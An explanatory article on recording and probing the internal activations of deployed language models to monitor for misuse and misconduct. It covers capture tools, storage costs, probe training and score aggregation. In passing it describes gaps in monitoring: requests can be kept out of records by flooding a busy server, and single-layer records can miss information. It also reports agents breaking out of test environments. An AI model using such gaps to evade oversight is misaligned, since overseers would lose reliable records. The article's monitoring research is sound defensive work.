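# Sparse, low-overhead monitoring of internal activity in deployed AI systems

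## What happens inside a running model, and why is it not all recorded?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, produce text by arithmetic. For each word or piece of a word it processes, a model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, then uses and discards them. Ordinary logs of a deployed model record prompts, answers and hardware measurements, but not activations. Activations can reveal some things that the answer does not show, and developers have begun to use them to watch for misuse, errors and misconduct by the model itself.

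A full log would contain every activation at the chosen layers for every token of every request. This would be enormous, so developers who want some trace of the model's internal activity keep a sparse record of only selected, changed, compressed or sampled signals. The auditor is the person, inside or outside the company, who later has to establish from that record what the model did.

### From text to numbers

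A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The example here is Kimi K2 Thinking, a model whose weights anyone can download. It has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, 61 layers and a width of 7,168, according to Moonshot AI's official model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The width is the length of the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each token as it passes through the layers.

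Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. After layer n the stream is therefore a plain sum:

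xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In "the contract lapsed because nobody renewed it", a head can copy information about "contract" into the stream at "it". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the serving software picks one token, which is the only part of this computation that the text records.

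In many large models, the feed-forward part of a layer is a mixture of experts. It contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), each such layer has 384 experts, of which 8 process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Each token passes through 32.6 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters, about 3%. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the residual stream is still 7,168 numbers wide whichever experts the router picks.

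A model serves a request in two phases. Li, Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* that the model first processes the prompt many tokens at a time (prefill), and arithmetic speed usually limits this phase. It then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), because each new token depends on the one before. To avoid recomputing the prompt at every step, the server keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Each decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry per layer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

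That cache already stores a large amount of internal activity. For a typical model of 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues put its size at about 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore fills about 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB H100 processor. Servers traditionally freed this memory as soon as the request ended. Newer systems keep parts of the cache longer so that a later request with the same opening can reuse the work, but they do this for speed, not to keep a record of the model's activity.

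### What activations add to a log of text

In principle, activations add no information to a complete text log if the auditor also has the model's weights, so the benefits of reading them are practical. Running the same tokens through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so the auditor can recompute them. A complete log contains every token the model processed, including system instructions, hidden reasoning and tool outputs.

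A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, adds little work because it can reuse results the model has already computed, while a second language model has to read the whole conversation afresh. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations with far less computation than monitors built from language models. It also cites detectors that look for invented facts by tracking how the internal vectors change from layer to layer. A probe's score is available while the model is still writing, so an operator can stop the answer halfway. Anything that shaped the answer must also be present in the computation in some form, even if the model's written explanation leaves it out.

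Activations are hard to interpret because they come without labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so the 512th number in the vector has no meaning by itself. Neurons also have to share the stream's limited dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension. Elhage and colleagues expected such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. They also saw hints that some components erase information written by earlier layers. If so, a record from one late layer would miss that information.

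A probe avoids the labelling problem by learning from examples, but it then detects the kinds of thing those examples show. Probes are the first stage of the internal monitoring that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments that summer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether probes catch kinds of misalignment (departures from intended behaviour) that nobody had in mind when building the probe.

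Activations also don't show what happened outside the model. If an agent sends a command to a server, the activations may reflect the choice of command and, later, the server's reply, but not what the command did on the server. According to Diario TI, for sensitive work the last stage of OpenAI's monitoring compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

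### The storage sum

Activations usually take 2 bytes per number. A residual-stream vector in Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,168 numbers, so recording one token at one layer takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, saved the activity of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire compares that amount of text to roughly half of English Wikipedia. It saved the data for research, not to monitor users. The calculation above puts the raw data at about 43 TB, and Goodfire reports about 33 TB on disk after compression. The two figures are consistent if compression reduced the size by a little under a quarter.

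Storing one vector from each of the 61 layers would take 874,496 bytes per token, or about 0.87 MB. The token's ID fits in 4 bytes, so the vectors would take more than 200,000 times as much space.

| What the record keeps | Per token | For 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token's number | 4 bytes | 12 GB |
| One layer, as Goodfire stored it | about 11,000 bytes | 33 TB |
| One layer, uncompressed | 14,336 bytes | 43 TB |
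| All 61 layers, uncompressed | 874,496 bytes | 2.6 PB |

Even the last row leaves out most of what the model computes. Inside the experts, each token produces another 9 × 2,048 numbers per layer, or about 1.1 million numbers over the 60 layers that have experts. Attention weights are far more numerous, because every token has one for each token before it, in each of 64 heads. For the last token of a 128,000-token prompt, the attention weights across all layers would take up roughly 1 GB. Yu and colleagues note that the fast attention routines in common use do not expose these weights, so an operator who wanted them would have to modify the routines.

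Newer models produce a larger record, but it grows more slowly than their parameter count. *Kimi K3*, the model card of the successor released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and the same width of 7,168. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as its predecessor, but its record is only about 1.5 times as large, at 1.33 MB per token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes how K3's layers can also use an attention score to read the residual streams of earlier layers, so they do not rely only on a single running sum. A vector saved at one layer may therefore omit information that a later layer retrieves from a layer before it.

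Recording activations requires moving them off the processor as well as storing them on disk. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second, all in prefill, on a machine with eight processors. At that rate, one layer produces about 200 MB per second, which is manageable, but all 61 layers produce about 12 GB per second, or roughly a petabyte per day from a single machine. Li and colleagues give speeds of 1 to 5 TB per second for the memory on the processor itself, but only gigabytes per second for a solid-state drive. The speed of the connection between the processor and the rest of the machine is somewhere between the two. Yu and colleagues explain that when activations arrive faster than this connection can carry them, they accumulate on the processor and eventually delay the model. Good capture software can only postpone this, because it cannot make the connection faster.

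### Ways to record less

Developers can score the signal in place, keep only the active or changed signals, compress the data, or sample the requests. They can combine these methods, and all four work well with the simplest way to reduce overhead, which is to monitor one layer instead of 61.

Scoring in place saves the most storage. The simplest probe multiplies each of the 7,168 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. The record then needs only one number per token, so Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take 6 GB at 2 bytes per score. OpenAI's first stage uses probes of this general kind. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company designed them to catch as many risks as possible, even if they raise false alarms. But somebody has to choose what to measure beforehand. If the probe measured requests about weapons, the stored scores are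 of little use to an auditor who later wants to know about deception.

Keeping only the active signals makes it possible to investigate more questions later. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of learned directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose 100 features are active for a token, and each needs 4 bytes for its identity and 2 for its strength. The record takes 600 bytes, about one twenty-fourth of the original vector. A delta record saves space over time by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. A mixture-of-experts model already produces a sparse signal, the router's choices of experts. Recording which 8 of 384 experts the router chose takes 9 bytes per layer, or 540 bytes per token for the whole of Kimi K2 Thinking. This record is small, but that alone does not make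 it informative.

Compressing the data doesn't restrict which questions can be asked of it, but Goodfire's figures suggest that compression may save little space. Rounding every number to 1 byte would halve the raw size but lose some precision. Neither step would bring a petabyte close to the size of a text log.

Sampling keeps a detailed record of a few requests and no record of the rest. OpenAI uses it as a backstop, sending a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to the next reviewer. But some partial records are not random samples. The software that Yu and colleagues built can drop requests from the record when the connection is overloaded, and one of its settings drops the most recent arrivals first. What is missing therefore depends on how busy the server was, and an auditor who treated the remaining requests as a random sample could get the totals badly wrong.

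A fifth option is to store only the text, at 4 bytes per token, and recompute the activations when someone asks for them. Recomputing is fast because the answer already exists, so the model can process all of it in prefill without generating it again. Goodfire ran finished texts through the model this way. At its rate of 14,000 tokens per second, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would take less than a second on one machine.

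Recomputation comes too late to stop anything. It also requires the exact weights, which the developer must keep after retiring the model, and the complete sequence of tokens. The recomputed numbers will be close to the originals but perhaps not identical. Yu and colleagues found that placing a hook, a point where software copies an activation, on the queries or keys could slightly change a model's 16-bit results, because it kept the compiler from merging two steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a difference of that size could send a token to another expert when the experts' scores are nearly tied. A rerun also shows only what these weights do with this text, not that the server used them on the day, which is a reason to store a small fingerprint of the original activations as well. Still, recomputation seems to be the best default for questions that arise only after the event, and anyone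 who proposes to store activations in bulk should be able to say what the stored copy offers that a rerun would not.

### Counting a monitor's errors

Whatever the record contains, someone will use it to separate bad cases from harmless ones, and some of those judgements will be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 100,000 requests, 100 of them truly bad, and a monitor sorts them as follows.

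| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that are bad, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. About eleven out of twelve alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of the harmless cases and 90% of the bad ones.

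Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100,000 requests were bad, the same monitor would catch 9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would fall below 1%. Serious misconduct is presumably rarer still. A developer may therefore tolerate many false alarms from a first monitor that uses little compute, but will not act on its flags alone. In a cascade, the first monitor decides which requests go to a second one that uses more compute. In the earlier example, with 100 bad requests, the second monitor would process 1,089 requests instead of 100,000. It could rule out the false alarms, but it would not receive the 10 bad requests that the first monitor missed.

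Those 10 also make recall hard to measure in deployment, because nobody knows they exist. A recall figure normally comes from a test set whose makers know which cases are bad, and it applies to real traffic only as far as the real cases resemble the test cases.

The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per token. At 1% per request, a monitor flags about one in 100 harmless requests. At 1% per token, if one flagged token is enough to flag the request, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly raise an alarm if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes a false alarm less likely, but an auditor still has to know which rate a developer is quoting.

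## How are signals copied out of a serving system without slowing it?

A large model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own fast memory. The rest of the machine, called the host, has the main memory, the disks and an ordinary processor that schedules requests. Keeping an activation means copying it from the GPU to the host while the model produces a token every few milliseconds. The simplest tools can more than double the time a model needs, while the best published software adds a few per cent, provided it doesn't copy too much.

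### Why ordinary hooks are slow

Developers write most models in PyTorch, a Python library with built-in hooks. A developer registers a function, and PyTorch calls it each time a chosen part of the model finishes running. The function is Python code that runs on the host, which is convenient for research but poorly suited to serving.

A forward pass, one run of the model over a batch of tokens, is a long series of kernels, small programs that the GPU executes one after another. The host normally has to launch each one. During decode, each kernel has little work to do, so the launches take up a good part of the time. Serving software avoids this by recording the whole series once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it without the host. The recording fixes the shapes and memory addresses of the data (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *OrigaMI*). A Python hook can't run inside the recording, so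 software that uses one has to go back to launching kernels one at a time. Blum and colleagues used two research tools that work this way to alter the activations of a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The mean time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens.

Many hooks also make the GPU wait, because the model does not continue until the host has received the copy. Yu and colleagues, who developed the DMI-Lib software, separated the two effects on the small model Qwen3-1.7B by timing one prefill step and then a decode step with different capture methods.

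| Capture method | Loses the CUDA graph | Waits for the copy | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | yes | yes | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | no | yes | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | yes | hardly | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | no | hardly | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Prefill produces a lot of data at once, so the main slowdown comes from waiting for the copy. In decode there is little to copy, and most of the slowdown comes from running without the graph. A capture system has to solve both problems, since a busy server is constantly running prefill and decode.

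Copies also take up GPU memory. Serving software fills nearly all of that memory with model weights and the key-value cache, and it reuses an activation's space as soon as the next computation no longer needs it. A hook that keeps the activation prevents that reuse. Schmitt-Ulms reports in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB for an 8,000-token prompt, and a server handles many prompts at once. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Hugging Face's built-in option kept everything until the batch finished and ran out of memory at 64 requests.

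The last constraint is the link between GPU and host, usually a PCIe connection, which on an H100 carries about 64 GB per second in each direction at best. Whether that is enough depends on the signal. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so its residual-stream vectors (called hidden states in serving software) take up 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 MB per token, across all layers. At that size, the link could carry the vectors for over 200,000 tokens per second, which is more than one H100 can process with this model. Attention weights take up much more space. For a 1,000-token prompt, one layer with 32 heads produces 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 2-byte weights, or 64 MB, compared with 8 MB of hidden states for the same layer. Doubling the prompt length doubles the size of the hidden states but quadruples that of the attention weights.

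### From hook to database in DMI-Lib

DMI-Lib moves the copying off the model's own path. The developer adds a hook point with two lines in the model's code. The hook point is an ordinary part of the model to PyTorch, so it can be placed at any intermediate value, whereas PyTorch's own hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of whole modules. When the forward pass reaches the hook point, a kernel copies the activation to another place in GPU memory, and the model continues with the original. This is quick because no data has left the GPU yet. Because the copying is done by a kernel, it becomes part of the CUDA graph.

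The copy goes into a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of GPU memory. The software writes new data after the old, and when it reaches the end of the block, it starts again at the beginning, where the host has already emptied the space. DMI-Lib reserves the block in advance, so the copies cannot take over memory used by the key-value cache. The reserved memory reduces capacity somewhat. With a 2 GB ring on an 80 GB H100, Qwen3-14B could process 116 requests at once instead of 124.

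After each copy, the GPU writes a 64-byte descriptor into a second ring, which the host can check with little overhead. The descriptor gives the data's position and length and marks it as ready. It leaves out which request the data belongs to, because the host already has that information. The host puts the batch together and, before the forward pass, lists the request numbers, token positions and shapes in the order the hooks will fire. The GPU therefore never has to stop to look up which request an activation belongs to.

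A background thread on the host watches for descriptors. Once enough data is ready, it copies a large batch across the link into pinned memory, a reserved part of main memory that the GPU can write to directly. A second thread moves the batch to ordinary memory, because pinned memory is scarce. DMI-Lib then matches each block of data with the next entry in the host's list, splits the block by request and token, and sends the pieces to ClickHouse, a database. If a model is spread over several GPUs, each has its own ring and threads, and the records are labeled so the parts can be joined later.

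The matching step relies on order alone, so if the list and the data ever slipped out of alignment by one place, every later activation would be recorded under the wrong request. An auditor could detect this with little compute by rerunning a few requests from the text log and comparing the activations.

### The cost in tests

Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests from two collections of chatbot conversations through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100. With one hidden-state hook per layer and two more at the end of the model, DMI-Lib added 1.0–3.3% to the running time, while the best of the other methods added 20.0–42.5%. With seven hooks per layer (224 to 280 in total), DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8%, compared with 34.0–59.8% for PyTorch hooks.

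These runs used Hugging Face's software, which is much slower than a real serving system, so a fixed amount of extra work adds a smaller percentage to the running time. The online test is a better guide to deployment because it ran the models in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with requests arriving at random intervals. DMI-Lib captured the hidden states of every layer during this test, and the average overhead was about 6% at moderate load. Up to 16 requests per second, the time per output token rose by less than 10% on all three models, for example from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B.

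Most of these tests kept the database in main memory, not on disk. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, writing to disk raised the total time from 384 to 403 seconds, or about 5%. The slowdown was small, but a run of under seven minutes cannot show how the disks would perform under weeks of traffic.

### When there is too much to copy

Yu and colleagues also overloaded the link on purpose, running only prefill, which produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 12.9–31.6% overhead. All 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, added 574.9–725.9%, so the run took about seven to eight times as long. PyTorch hooks were only slightly worse, at 807.0%. A larger ring buffer only delayed the slowdown.

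There are two ways to reduce the overhead. One is to select fewer hooks before the run. When Yu and colleagues varied the selection, DMI-Lib's overhead stayed between 0.4% and 16.9%. The other is to keep all the hooks but observe fewer requests, which cut an overhead of 692.0% to 55.8%, still far too high for a live service.

The two experiments did not hold the amount of data constant, so they don't show exactly how the savings from dropping hooks and dropping requests compare. But the way copying works suggests choosing which hooks to run before choosing which requests to record. A hook that is switched off disappears from the CUDA graph, so the GPU does no work for it. If the operator drops requests instead, the GPU still runs the copying kernel at every hook. Discarding data after it reaches the host helps least, because the data has already crossed the link, so this saves only storage.

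As with probes, the drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which signals matter. *Herschel* (2026), which addresses the related problem of finding out why a serving system is slow, offers a partial solution. It recommends attaching detailed measurement to a running system for a limited time when an investigation needs it, because recording everything all the time uses too many resources. The same approach could work for activations after an alarm, but it would not help with misconduct that nobody had noticed.

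DMI-Lib has two policies for when the ring still starts to fill up. By default, the software checks the ring before each forward pass, and if it is filling up, the model waits while the host empties it. This keeps the record complete but delays users' answers.

Under the best-effort policy, the model does not wait. The software lists the requests in the batch to keep, and the copying kernel skips the others. The operator can choose which requests to skip first. The "drop-recent" setting skips the newest, on the reasoning that older requests are closer to finishing and will give more complete records.

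That is sensible for research, but it leaves busy periods underrepresented in an auditor's record, and automated misuse often comes in bursts. Someone who knew about the setting could even flood the server with long prompts to try to keep a later request out of the record.

The other setting, "keep-by-pattern", seems better for auditing. It protects requests that match a rule, which can be a set of request numbers. An operator could pick those numbers at random beforehand, so that recording would not depend on how busy the server was, provided the chosen requests fit through the link. Under either setting, the operator should log every drop, because known gaps harm an audit much less than hidden ones.

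### Goodfire's pipeline for a trillion parameters

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Goodfire arrived at a similar design while working with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. Its engineers modified SGLang, another open-source serving program, to copy each activation into a reserved buffer on the GPU and put a small record of it in a ring buffer on the host. A background thread waits for the copy to finish, then moves the data to pinned memory. Another thread compresses the data and writes it to disk.

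To keep the GPUs busy, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and splits long texts over several forward passes. Much of the work was bookkeeping, because the last thread has to separate the texts, rejoin the split ones, and label every vector with its text and position. Goodfire copied the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so a single copy was complete.

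At 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, Goodfire's 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours on one machine or six hours on ten. The engineers built the system to collect training data for a sparse autoencoder, which allowed shortcuts that a monitor could not use. The model only had to do prefill, so they left out support for CUDA graphs. The Qwen3-1.7B measurements suggest that running without CUDA graphs would slow decode considerably, and a live service spends much of its time in decode. Goodfire also copied only one layer and does not report the same machine's speed without capture, so the result shows that the copying works at this scale but not how much it would slow a live service.

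It is unclear whether DMI-Lib's overhead would grow on a model such as Kimi K2 Thinking. The load on the link may not be the problem, because Kimi produces almost the same amount of data per unit of arithmetic as Qwen3-14B. It produces about 0.87 MB of hidden states per token, compared with about 0.41 MB across Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, but it also uses 32.6 billion parameters for each token, a little over twice as many. Coordination across many GPUs and machines is probably harder. Yu and colleagues tested up to four GPUs and measured overheads of 1.7–3.3%. In July 2026, the team still described the software on its project page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, as a research preview for the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families.

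*vLLM-Lens*, a research plug-in released through a UK government code repository, does run across machines. Its developers used it to apply three lie-detection probes to models of up to a trillion parameters, with Kimi-K2.5 spread over four machines. Extracting one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower, but they measured this on a 30-billion-parameter model with a single GPU. Losing a fifth of capacity to monitor one layer would be a large loss for a deployed service.

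### Later capture tools

vLLM now has its own way to save hidden states. Some serving systems speed up writing with a small draft model that guesses the next tokens and takes the large model's hidden states as input. vLLM's developers reused that route, as Schmitt-Ulms describes. They attach a dummy draft model that makes no guesses and simply stores the hidden states in its own key-value cache, from which existing software can write them to disk. The first version made the model wait during writing. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the later documentation, describes background writing threads. In the version that Schmitt-Ulms describes, the software saves only the prompt's hidden states. An auditor would have to send the finished answer through the model again as a prompt to obtain the rest.

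ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares DMI-Lib with vLLM's own method on Qwen3-4B, using an A100, an older GPU. vLLM's method reduced prefill speed by 20.4% with one request at a time and 41.7% with 32. DMI-Lib reduced it by 14.0% and 2.7%, although it captured about 13 times as much data. The 2.7% figure needs some caution, partly because the developers tested their own product. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, so 13 times its 37 hidden states is about 2.5 MB per token. At the reported 24,000 tokens per second, that is roughly 59 GB per second, but an A100's link carries at most about 32, so not all the data can have reached the host at that pace. A long run with the same hooks would presumably end in the overload that Yu and colleagues themselves had measured.

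IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook has improved a good deal since Yu and colleagues tested it. In their online test, the early version took 152–252 milliseconds to produce the first token, against 12–34 without capture, because it waited for each copy and could not use CUDA graphs. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a version from November that builds the capture into the graph by default. They report a small overhead in decoding but give no figure. In a configuration file, the operator lists the layers and token positions to copy, and Ko and colleagues advise keeping that list as short as possible. According to the project page, *vLLM Hook*, copying signals from only the last token of a prompt takes the same time however long the prompt is.

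### Leaving the activations on the GPU

Scoring signals on the GPU saves the most copying and storage. OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, places probes and similar small programs inside the CUDA graph, so typically only a few bytes per request leave the GPU. Blum and colleagues ran nine such programs one at a time on four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters, and measured an average throughput loss of 1.84%. Running six programs together reduced throughput by a little under 10%. An operator can switch a program on or off in microseconds without restarting the service, and a program that is off adds no overhead. This makes it practical to keep a more compute-intensive check loaded for when it is needed.

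OrigaMI can also extract attention weights, which fast attention routines normally discard. It keeps only those above a threshold. The weights that one token gives to all earlier tokens add up to one, so at most ten can exceed 0.1, whatever the length of the prompt. On prompts of about 16,000 tokens, this extraction reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the weights a second time. If the list of saved weights overflows, the software marks that request's output as incomplete, which would be a useful precaution in other capture tools too.

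Some analyses need too much compute or memory to run this way. A sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU and reduced the number of requests the server could handle at once from 50 to about 35. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by computing only the few features that its classifiers use. With 1,000 classifiers running on Gemma-2-9B, vLLM kept 97–98% of its normal throughput and 99.8% of its key-value cache.

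## How does a probe turn internal activity into a score, and when is a second check called?

A probe that runs on the GPU turns each token's activation into one number. A long request produces thousands of these scores, so the operator needs a rule for combining them into one, and that rule strongly affects what the probe misses. Even with a good rule, probes usually make too many errors for an operator to block users on their scores alone. Developers therefore send some requests to a second monitor that uses more compute.

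### Training a linear probe

A linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the activation. For a token with activation x, it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the width of the residual stream, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The raw score z can be any number, and the second line converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a z of 4 gives p = 0.98.

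Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful examples have the activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two harmless ones have (0, 2) and (1, 3). Training starts with both weights and the constant at zero, so every example gets p = 0.5. For each example, the training program subtracts p from the correct answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and multiplies the activation by the difference. The program then adds the average of the four results, (0.5, −0.5), to the weights. The constant stays at zero because the four differences add up to zero.

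After this one step, both harmful examples have z = 1 and p = 0.73, and both harmless ones have z = −1 and p = 0.27. A new activation of (4, 1) would get z = 1.5 and count as harmful. More steps push the two groups further apart.

The procedure picks up any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where they trained probes to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They used the language model GPT-4o to write the training examples, and its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They changed how they generated the examples and filtered out those in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the correct label. The finished probe still rated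 a message about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed.

Training examples usually have one label for the whole request rather than one per token, so the rule for combining token scores is normally part of training too.

### Combining the scores of a whole request

Suppose a request of 10,000 tokens contains ten harmful tokens in a row. The harmful tokens have z = 5, the others have z = −2, and the operator raises an alarm if the combined score is above 0.

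The mean is (10 × 5 + 9,990 × −2) / 10,000 = −1.993. A completely harmless request of the same length would score −2, and ordinary variation between requests would easily hide a difference of 0.007. The maximum is 5, which triggers an alarm immediately.

But the maximum depends on a single token, so false alarms become more likely as requests get longer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0. A harmless request of 100 tokens would then raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, one of 10,000 tokens 63% of the time, and one of a million tokens almost always. The operator can raise the threshold for longer prompts, but will then miss harmful passages with lower scores.

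A maximum of rolling means is a compromise that averages the scores in every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The ten harmful tokens still give 5, while one stray token with z = 5 among nine harmless ones gives (5 − 18) / 10 = −1.3. But ten harmful tokens scattered across the request would also give −1.3.

A moving average updates one running number s after every token:

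s_new = αz + (1 − α)s_old

The request's score is the highest value that s reaches. With α = 0.5, the stray token raises s from −2 to 1.5, which is enough for an alarm. A smaller α smooths the scores more but makes s slower to respond.

Attention weighting uses two learned vectors. One, v, gives each token its score, and the other, q, determines how much that score counts:

score = Σ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ)

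Suppose q·x is higher by 5 for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, so each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight. The score is 3.3 for a request of 500 tokens, but it falls to −1.1 at 10,000 tokens and −1.99 at a million, because the harmless tokens become numerous enough to outweigh the harmful ones.

| Rule | Ten harmful tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
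| Mean | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Attention weighting | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 4.99 | 1.5 |
| Highest mean of ten neighbours | 5 | −1.3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

MultiMax extends the maximum to several sets of weights, called heads. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head separately and adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In this formula, yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network transforms it. Different heads can respond to different signs of harm, but each additional head makes it more likely that a stray token will raise the score.

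All these rules work while the model is generating text, without storing the activations. A maximum or a moving average needs one stored number, and a rolling mean needs the last few scores. Attention weighting needs two numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight, so it doesn't have to go back over the whole text for every new token.

The best rule for combining token scores depends on where the evidence is in the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 6,500 test conversations from six existing datasets. Attention weighting, the plain mean and a mean weighted by each token's own score did best, while using only the last token's score did consistently badly. The conversations had at most 4,000 tokens, and whether a conversation was high-stakes often depended on the whole text. A request for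 an attack hidden in a large codebase is very different because the evidence is in a small part of a long input.

### Million-token prompts in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to recognise because legitimate security work involves many of the same questions. The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the model processes the prompt.

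The training set was small, with 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary ones and 41 conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and nearly all of it was short. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different. It included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked, and very long prompts with a short request before, after or between entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. After they removed the long attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 remained.

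The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They chose thresholds and ranked the designs using a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
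|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest rolling mean, with attention weights | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
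| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results closely match the toy example. The mean missed almost every long attack and attention weighting missed most of them, although both handled short attacks reasonably well. MultiMax caught nearly all the long attacks but raised far more false alarms. A version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary prompts. The rolling mean, which uses attention weights within windows of ten tokens, kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

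Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Without long training prompts, an automated search for probe designs did about as well as the rolling mean. A program called AlphaEvolve used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the probe's code, trying about 2,500 designs. The search produced rules much like MultiMax, and the best design had a weighted error of 2.53%.

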